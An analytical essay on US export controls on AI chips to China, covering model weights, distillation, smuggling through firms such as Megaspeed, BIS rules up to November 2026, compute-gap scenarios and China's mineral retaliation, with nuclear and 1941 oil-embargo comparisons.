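A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without repeating the training, which accounts for most of the expense.

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union much of the American bomb design, but the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors. The release of a model's weights, by contrast, lets someone with moderate skill bypass the chips needed to train it, and Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel. The owner may even give the weights away, as Moonshot did.

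Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it for many users and different skills to build a better one. Even so, secrecy may not protect a lead well. In his study of the Manhattan Project, which Hatz reviews, Toby Ord concluded that AI developers with security as tight as Los Alamos's would still leak their key ideas and have rivals close behind.

### Distillation and the accusation against six firms

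In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones, without breaking into the strong model's developer's systems. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. The weaker model learns more if the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, so American companies now try to hide that reasoning.

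Distillation is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. It also gets around chip controls in a way that uranium buyers can't get around nuclear controls, because the American company's own chips do part of the computing. Nathan Lambert wrote in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, that getting access to a forbidden model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

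Lambert was responding to Anthropic, which had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, which he considered negligible. He estimated that the other two had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text, enough to improve a model meaningfully.

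In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three firms Anthropic had named. The agencies said these firms had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, often through a grey market of resellers and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the firms' model development.

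Some details of the agencies' account are puzzling. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thought that Fable 5 had probably come too late to affect K3. Distillation may still have been extensive, but these problems make it harder to trust the agencies' account of how much it contributed.

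A US official told Reuters that Washington believed large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distillation gives a model a useful start in reasoning but is far from the main source of Chinese progress.

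Lambert gives a technical reason to expect distillation to matter less over time. Developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model has to make these attempts itself, which takes a lot of computing, and another model's answers can't replace them. Copied answers help most when a developer enters a new field. On this evidence, distillation saves Chinese companies time and chips, but they still have to do much of the difficult work themselves.

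Blocking distillation would be a better test, because the American lead should then grow if distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress. Anthropic added new defences in October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). But the Commerce Department also tightened access to chips a month later, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that both caused delays to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, so we cannot tell from the delays which mattered more.

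### Doing more with fewer chips

Better algorithms can also weaken chip controls by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount halved every year, an invented rate, the training run that took 39,000 chips would take about 4,900 three years later. Bomb designers also learned to use less fissile material, but the physics of a chain reaction sets a minimum.

The research behind these savings can be very hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

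Having more chips still helps a developer find out which ideas are worth using, because many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. But many developers will eventually be able to train a model that only a few companies can train today, so Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls may influence when an ability spreads rather than whether it does.

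### Will AI's strategic value arrive gradually or suddenly?

The bomb's value was less all-or-nothing than AI Frontiers suggests, because a few bombs can deter an enemy without letting their owner control it. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and could not make Moscow accept its terms. Yet a small arsenal probably helps protect North Korea from attack.

AI can also have thresholds. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and a real intruder who got that far might have gained little. A modest improvement that let the model finish all 32 steps would matter much more than earlier improvements.

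The strongest reason to expect a sudden change is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose one country is four months ahead when its models become good enough to triple the speed of its research. By the time its rival reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made 12 months' worth of progress at the old speed. If research speed triples again at that level, the leader will be 36 months' worth ahead by the time the rival gets there. The rival is still four months behind on the calendar, but the leader now makes far more progress in those four months.

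Hendrycks and colleagues think such a lead could eventually produce a "strategic monopoly", which would leave other states at the leader's mercy. For example, AI might find hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, or make missile defence work, so that a rival's nuclear weapons would no longer deter an attack. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, could give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

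Those who expect gradual effects can cite several reasons. AI researchers still need chips for their experiments, and Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of chips limits frontier research. If it limits research severely, tripling the number of ideas will not triple the speed of progress. A rival could also copy the leader's discoveries through theft or distillation. Finding submarines or stopping missiles would take sensors, factories and tests as well as designs, which would give other governments time to respond.

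Scher wrote in June 2026 that people still mattered in AI research but that AI would probably take over much more of it within several years. Given the numbers above, a steady four-month gap would not settle the argument. Better evidence would be how much the leading models can do that their rivals cannot, and whether that difference is growing.

### Which nuclear lessons depend on the likeness?

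Lessons about inspection depend heavily on how closely AI chips resemble fissile material. Nuclear accounting works because uranium cannot be in two places at once, so inspectors can discover when some is missing from a plant. Officials could count chips in much the same way. But a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory of models would not reveal the theft. Nuclear delays are also a poor guide to how long a rival will take if it can copy a finished model, because bomb programmes spent much of their time making the fissile material.

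The commitment problem does not depend on chips resembling uranium, and it would be more dangerous if AI became strategically valuable suddenly. The Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan and India's objection to the NPT apply to AI too, because both concerned who would be allowed to stay ahead. Britain's experience with inverters also applies, since an embargo is weaker wherever another supplier will sell.

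Secrecy can make mistakes harder to correct in either field. Few people could correct General Groves's mistaken estimates of Soviet uranium, and few could correct a government's mistakes about Chinese chips or models if it hid its evidence.

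## Have the chip controls preserved an American lead?

By recent estimates, the United States has roughly six to nine times as much AI computing power as China, although its best models are only about four months ahead. The chip controls explain part of the compute advantage, since Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to get chips that the United States would not sell them. It is hard to know how large a part, because the controls have had big gaps, Washington has reversed some restrictions, and American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones anyway.

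### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licences at the US Commerce Department, introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. Companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making advanced chips, and BIS normally refused. The rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the data connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

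The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the data-connection test. The main measure became total processing performance, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, and any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence. The bureau also extended the rule to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and to some 40 other countries that might pass chips on. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,370. It is poor at training large models, but its fast memory makes it good at running them.

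Singapore and Malaysia were not among the 40 countries, so a company there could buy any number of chips without a licence as long as it was not Chinese. Chinese designers could also try to use front companies to order their own chips from foreign factories, known as foundries. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a part made by the foundry TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020.

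President Biden's officials tried to close both routes in their last days in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made foundries presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company was involved. The AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing to the whole world. It would have let eighteen close allies buy freely and given most other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, quotas equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s each up to 2027.

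Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Chip companies and some allied governments protested, and two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but took 18 months to issue one.

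### Reversals over the H20 and H200

The administration also kept changing what China itself could buy. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about security risks in the chip and discouraging companies from buying it. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

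In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. It capped shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers and required buyers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

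Supporters of these sales wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. But Washington had changed its policy three times in nine months, which gave any Chinese company a good reason to look for a supplier that Washington could not cut off.

### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could still rent thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre, because the rules covered where chips went and who owned them, but mostly not who used them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that provides large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Unusually, the bureau stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the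 National Security Council had written the rule.

The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million in one data centre or a linked group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, which would take about 14 years to complete a very large training run on the assumptions used earlier. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for many experiments, but not enough to train a leading model. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

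BIS also began to require licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies headquartered in the United States. It gave foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from a Chinese designer was not restricted. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, though the new rule serves some of the same purposes in fewer countries.

The effects began almost at once. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold.

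The chip controls still have one large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, because a chip sale within the country is not an export.

Governments have closed gaps in the chip controls much faster than they closed gaps in the nuclear controls. Nuclear suppliers took 18 years after India's test to agree on full-scope safeguards, while BIS took one year to restrict the A800 and H800. But a year is a long time in AI, and nobody could take back the H800s that China had already bought.

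### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore, is at the centre of the smuggling scandal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* by Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, draws partly on New York Times reporting to describe how the company bought its chips. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, to a newly registered Singaporean one. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

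Megaspeed then had no customers and no experience running a data centre, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It still signed up the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. The sellers needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

Investigators have to establish whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company behind a Singaporean front, in which case those purchases required licences that nobody had. They also have to establish whether it moved chips into China, which required a licence whoever owned it. However, McGuire and many others regarded renting compute to Alibaba from a data centre outside China as a loophole until November 2026. BIS made claims in the new rule about the legality of some earlier rentals, but Morrison Foerster considers them contestable.

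Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire thinks one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States has blacklisted. Aivres could buy the chips without a licence because it was in the United States.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it with Singaporean officials in June 2025, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), an automated news summary. *Recursive Self-Denial*, from the American research firm Rhodium Group, relays reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that it delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months. The Justice Department asked for the case and opened a criminal investigation, according to a New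 York Times report repeated in EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Anyone sending them goods covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which Commerce will normally refuse. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

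By then the case had become a scandal. Leaks in November revealed an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, whom they described as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Elon Musk and David Sacks, who advise Trump on technology, have cast doubt on the spying claim. Jensen Huang resigned but returned within weeks, and in early December he testified to both houses of Congress.

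Jensen Huang told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also said he had not known that Megaspeed was diverting chips. A Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear on 17 December.

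Huang did not tell the senators how many chips went to Megaspeed. McGuire considers this the most important question, because without the number nobody can judge how much the evasion helped China. He also sees the case as a warning against leaving enforcement to the companies that profit from the sales.

### Bills before Congress

Three bills still before Congress in early December 2026 would tighten the controls and make it harder for a president to relax them. The AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). As of October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate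 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

China already cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet lithography, and the MATCH Act would also ban sales of the next best kind, deep ultraviolet immersion machines. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to be able to report their location, and companies to tell the government if chips were diverted. These requirements would have helped anyone trying to count Megaspeed's chips. On 5 December, McGuire expected Congress to pass both acts by the end of the year.

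### How many chips reached China?

Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

Much of their evidence is private, but they also use public trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan reports with China. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach.

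Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade will be worth at least $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips. The estimate leaves out rented chips and chips sent on from the United States, and they believe the latter are the largest source. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data, and outsiders cannot check the private part. CNAS, a Washington think tank, earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. These numbers are large for a system of controls, but China would have bought far more chips if it had been free to.

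### China's own chips

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, a 910C is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. If Huawei met its plan and SemiAnalysis is right, several years of smuggling brought China more computing power than a year's production of the 910C.

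China cannot make enough of these chips to meet demand. SMIC, the main Chinese foundry, has to print fine circuits with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024 and which Chinese companies are still learning to make in quantity. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

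### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group compared how two American policies would affect the compute gap, which it defines as the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. Under a transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese companies rent from the big American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, the United States stops smuggling and remote access, and withdraws the H200 licences. This doubles the gap in 2027 from six times to 12.

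| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under the strict policy, Chinese production matters most by 2030, because Chinese companies have little other compute. If American compute is the same in both cases, the ratios of 17 and 5 imply that China would have more than three times as much compute with fast production growth as with slow growth. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled mix of the two policies. It also thinks Washington would have to end smuggling and unregulated rentals under either policy, since it can hardly bargain over access that Chinese companies already get without conceding anything.

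*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a higher estimate of the present American advantage, about nine times. The two estimates may count some chips differently, particularly rented and smuggled ones.

### Why a large compute lead has produced a small model lead

Training compute doubles about every six months, so a country with a sixth to a ninth of the leader's compute would be 16 to 19 months behind if compute were all that mattered. The actual gap is about four months, and there are several possible reasons it is smaller. American compute is divided among several rival companies, which use much of it to serve customers. Chinese developers have also learned from published research, found ways to use fewer chips, and distilled American models.

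It is also unclear how much of the compute lead comes from the controls. Alibaba said in 2025 that it would invest about $53 billion in AI and cloud computing over three years, while Amazon invested well over $100 billion in that year alone, much of it in data centres. Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought better chips, but some of the gap would exist without the controls.

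### The case that the controls bought decisive time

Supporters of the controls think that even a small lead in models could become decisive if AI begins to automate AI research. Rhodium Group attributes this view to Anthropic and many advocates of tough controls, who expect such automation to be only months away and think the United States should use its compute lead while it has one. Parrack argues that compute would then matter more than it does today, because a country with nine times the chips could run many more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

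Another argument for the chip controls is safety. If the most advanced AI is dangerous enough that American companies should slow down, they can do so without risking their lead only if China slows down too, and the controls are one way to slow China.

The controls have constrained Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip embargo, not a lack of money, was the company's problem. Buyers also smuggle Nvidia chips, which they would not bother to do if Huawei's were as good and as plentiful. But this shows only that the controls have delayed China. Whether the delay is decisive depends on how much AI will speed up research, which nobody knows yet.

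### The case that they hastened Chinese self-reliance

Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that China will build its own chip industry sooner if it cannot buy American chips, and that the United States will lose a customer that depended on American suppliers. Huang has an obvious interest in selling to China, just as Anthropic has an interest in weaker Chinese competitors.

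China wanted to be self-reliant in chips long before the controls. In 2015 its government aimed to make 70 per cent of the chips the country needed by 2025, and it missed the target by a wide margin. The controls may have influenced Chinese companies more than the government. Before 2022, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had little reason to use Huawei's chips because Nvidia's were better. Now they have to buy Chinese chips and write software for them, which gives Huawei the revenue and engineering help it lacked. The Soviet Union under CoCom had no private technology companies to push its factories to improve.

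By Rhodium's figures, Chinese self-reliance could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030, but it would not make the American lead smaller than under a transactional policy. If the opponents are entirely right, strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and a transactional policy keeps it slow. The American lead in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement has still given a larger lead in 2027. If they are wrong and Chinese production grows slowly either way, the lead in 2030 is 17-fold under strict enforcement and fivefold under a transactional policy. The opponents' case is stronger over a longer period, because a China with its own lithography machines would be permanently beyond the reach of American controls.

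### Telling the two arguments apart

McGuire wants investigators to trace Nvidia's deliveries to each data centre, which could show how much compute the controls denied China. If Chinese companies got most of the chips they wanted anyway, the controls neither delayed China much nor gave it much reason to make its own chips.

The self-reliance argument implies that Chinese companies order fewer domestic chips when they can buy American ones. The H20 and H200 sales might have tested this, but Beijing discouraged the H20 purchases. If Beijing protects Huawei's sales whatever Washington allows, selling American chips will do little to keep China dependent on them. Researchers should also look at which machines Chinese foundries use to expand. If the foundries rely on ASML machines bought in earlier years, that would point to gaps in the controls. Growth from new Chinese machines would fit the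 self-reliance argument better.

The restrictions on rented compute will provide another test once existing data centres reach their deadline in February 2027. Researchers could separate the effect of these restrictions from that of the crackdown on distillation by looking at the abilities that depend most on reinforcement learning. If Chinese models fall behind mainly in those abilities, a chip shortage is the more likely cause.

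## Have the chip controls made confrontation with China more likely?

The chip controls have already helped to cause an economic confrontation. China has answered many of them by restricting minerals that Western factories need, and its truce with the United States expires on 10 January 2027. It is much less clear whether the controls make a military confrontation more likely, and four years of them have not led to one. The arguments that the controls could lead to one depend on how badly China needs the chips and how else it can respond to losing them.

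### Measures and countermeasures

When the controls appeared in October 2022, one observer called them "an act of war", according to The Wire China (2025). China at first did little more than complain to the World Trade Organization, but its later responses were much stronger.

| Date | American measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | Trade complaint in December |
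| March to July 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan join the controls on machines | Bars Micron's memory chips from critical infrastructure; in July, announces export licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | Export licences for graphite |
| December 2024 | Controls on advanced memory and more machines | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States; investigates Nvidia for antitrust violations |
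| February to April 2025 | Tariffs on almost all Chinese goods, rising to 145 per cent | Tariffs, and export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them |
| May to July 2025 | Bans sales of chip design software, then lifts the ban | Agrees in June to speed up rare-earth licences |
| September and October 2025 | Extends its blacklists to affiliates of listed companies | Controls five more rare earths, and foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese material |
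| 30 October 2025 | Truce: suspends the affiliates rule and lowers tariffs | Truce: suspends the October controls and agrees to end investigations of American chip companies |
| November 2026 | Restricts rented computing power | Threatens countermeasures |

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for car motors and missiles. Gallium and germanium are used in advanced chips and communications equipment, and antimony in munitions.

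The dates suggest that China was retaliating. It announced its graphite controls three days after the American chip controls of October 2023, and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony one day after those of December 2024 (Wachtmeister 2025, *China's mineral export restrictions*). Wachtmeister attributes the mineral controls of 2023 and 2024 mainly to the chip controls, and those of 2025 mainly to President Trump's tariffs. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, treats the rare-earth licence requirements of April 2025 as a response to the chip controls too, but China announced them two days after a large tariff rise, which fits Wachtmeister's account better.

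China may have had other motives. Restricting exports of raw minerals keeps them cheaper for Chinese manufacturers than for foreign ones, and it can slow Western rearmament. The export control law behind these measures took effect in 2020, before the chip controls but after Washington restricted Huawei's access to American chips. China's refusals to buy American chips are just as hard to interpret. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The order punished Nvidia, but it also created customers for Huawei.

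The worst crisis began that month. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains that the affiliates rule extended American blacklists to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The rule came ten days after Trump and Xi had agreed by telephone to meet. On 9 October China announced rare earth export controls that would have applied to factories worldwide. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and said he might cancel the meeting. Three weeks later the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, and each side suspended its latest measure for a year.

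China's October controls look like retaliation for the affiliates rule, but on a much larger scale. China's commerce ministry paired the two measures in its statement on the truce, quoted by the research firm Kharon. Many people saw the controls as an unprovoked escalation, and Wachtmeister's chronology does not mention the affiliates rule.

The two governments published no joint text and seem to have interpreted the truce differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said that new Chinese licences would in effect remove the mineral controls imposed since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* called the status of the April 2025 controls ambiguous. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that those controls, which cover seven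 rare earths, were still in force a year later.

Smaller exchanges continued during the truce. In June 2026 the Pentagon added more Chinese companies to a list of firms it links to China's military. China then cut off ten American companies from dual-use goods, including MP Materials, which runs the only working rare-earth mine in the United States (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*). In August China tightened controls on drone exports in response to American restrictions on its telecommunications and other equipment. It called its measures "overall restrained" (China Daily, 2026, *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs*).

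### How China describes the controls

China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", which means applying one country's laws to conduct in another. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

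China defends its mineral controls in much the same terms that American officials use for chip controls. The commerce ministry says they safeguard national security, and for antimony it also cited "international obligations such as non-proliferation". Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* pointed out that China's December 2024 ban copied America's long-arm rules. So Beijing can't be objecting to export controls in general.

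China has a stronger complaint about the purpose of the chip controls. American officials wrote in the December 2024 rule that it was meant to "impair" China's ability to produce advanced chips. The NPT also kept most states behind a few others, but it offered them peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons either. Washington has offered China nothing comparable in return for accepting the chip controls, so Beijing sees almost no legitimacy in them.

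### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

The United States released its rule on rented computing power three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The administration almost certainly knew how close the two dates were, because Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had negotiated an extension of the truce in September and his department helped write the rule.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that it would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). The day after that, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that he had not done this for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that as long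 as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

They reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Trump's meeting went ahead despite the rule, and China did not get the rule changed there. Four days later the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies.

China had reasons to wait. Before the meeting, Ryan Hass, who advised President Obama on China, thought Beijing wanted to "prolong this fragile stability" for as long as it could (quoted in The Business Times, *AI chips, rare earths and trade*, 2026). The truce's expiry on 10 January is also a natural time for China to respond. It comes about five weeks before data centres that already serve large Chinese customers need licences under the new rule.

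Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the dispute had shifted from tariffs to export controls, and that the main question was what it would take to extend the truce. American officials complain that China is already delivering fewer rare earths than it promised, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably not commit fully to strict enforcement, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

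### Two countries with a bottleneck each

The United States and its allies control the designs of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. China refines 91 per cent of the world's rare earths and makes 93 per cent of the most widely used rare-earth magnets. Each side can therefore stop factories in the other's territory.

The chip controls could lead to conflict through a series of small steps. One government closes what it regards as a loophole, and the other sees a new restriction and retaliates. The first then treats the retaliation as a new offence. American tariffs on China escalated this way in 2025, rising from 10 to 145 per cent in just over nine weeks.

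The exchanges over chips and minerals have been less one-sided. China's early mineral controls did not deter the United States, which tightened its chip controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. China's gallium exports fell almost to zero, and the European price of gallium rose by 365 per cent. But the US Geological Survey estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy only about $3.1 billion, although the loss could delay some military production.

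Rare earths gave China more leverage because carmakers need magnets made from them. Chinese magnet exports fell by 73 per cent in May 2025, which threatened to stop car production in the United States and Europe. By early July, China had agreed to speed up export licences and Washington had lifted its ban on chip design software. The October crisis also ended in a deal. So far, the two governments have bargained once each could seriously damage the other.

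The United States and China may not always manage to hold back. The Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission have each taken steps that China answered, so a president who wants to keep the truce has to restrain several agencies at once. Each country is also trying to become less dependent on the other. The US government has invested in MP Materials, a rare-earth producer, and China is building its chip industry. Whichever country succeeds first will have less reason for restraint.

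Even then, a government that loses access to a vital good can go without it, make its own or offer concessions. Tit-for-tat explains how relations get worse, but not why anyone would choose to fight.

### The oil embargo of 1941

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *When Trade Leads to War* (2022) that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. His theory qualifies the common argument that trade prevents war because fighting would interrupt it. In his view, a state that depends heavily on foreign goods and expects to lose them may fight to secure them before it gets weaker.

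Suppose, using invented numbers, that trade in some vital good is worth 10 to a state while it lasts and −10 if it is cut off. If the state thinks trade has an 80 per cent chance of continuing, it values peace at 6. If the chance falls to 20 per cent, peace is worth −6, and a war worth −2 looks better. A state only a fifth as dependent would value peace at −1.2 with the same poor odds, so it would not fight. In this example, a state chooses war only if it is both heavily dependent on trade and pessimistic about keeping it.

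Japan had both in 1941. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. When it occupied southern Indochina in July, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets, and the oil sales stopped. Japan had less than two years' worth of oil in storage. It decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and in December it attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

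Historians disagree about how deliberate the embargo was. Some think Roosevelt wanted to keep selling Japan limited amounts of oil, and that officials under Dean Acheson turned the freeze into a complete ban. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and part of a long-standing American strategy of using Japan's dependence on foreign oil. If the first account is right, the case is partly a warning about officials who go further than their president intended. The affiliates rule of September 2025 would then be a more worrying precedent than any single control, however large.

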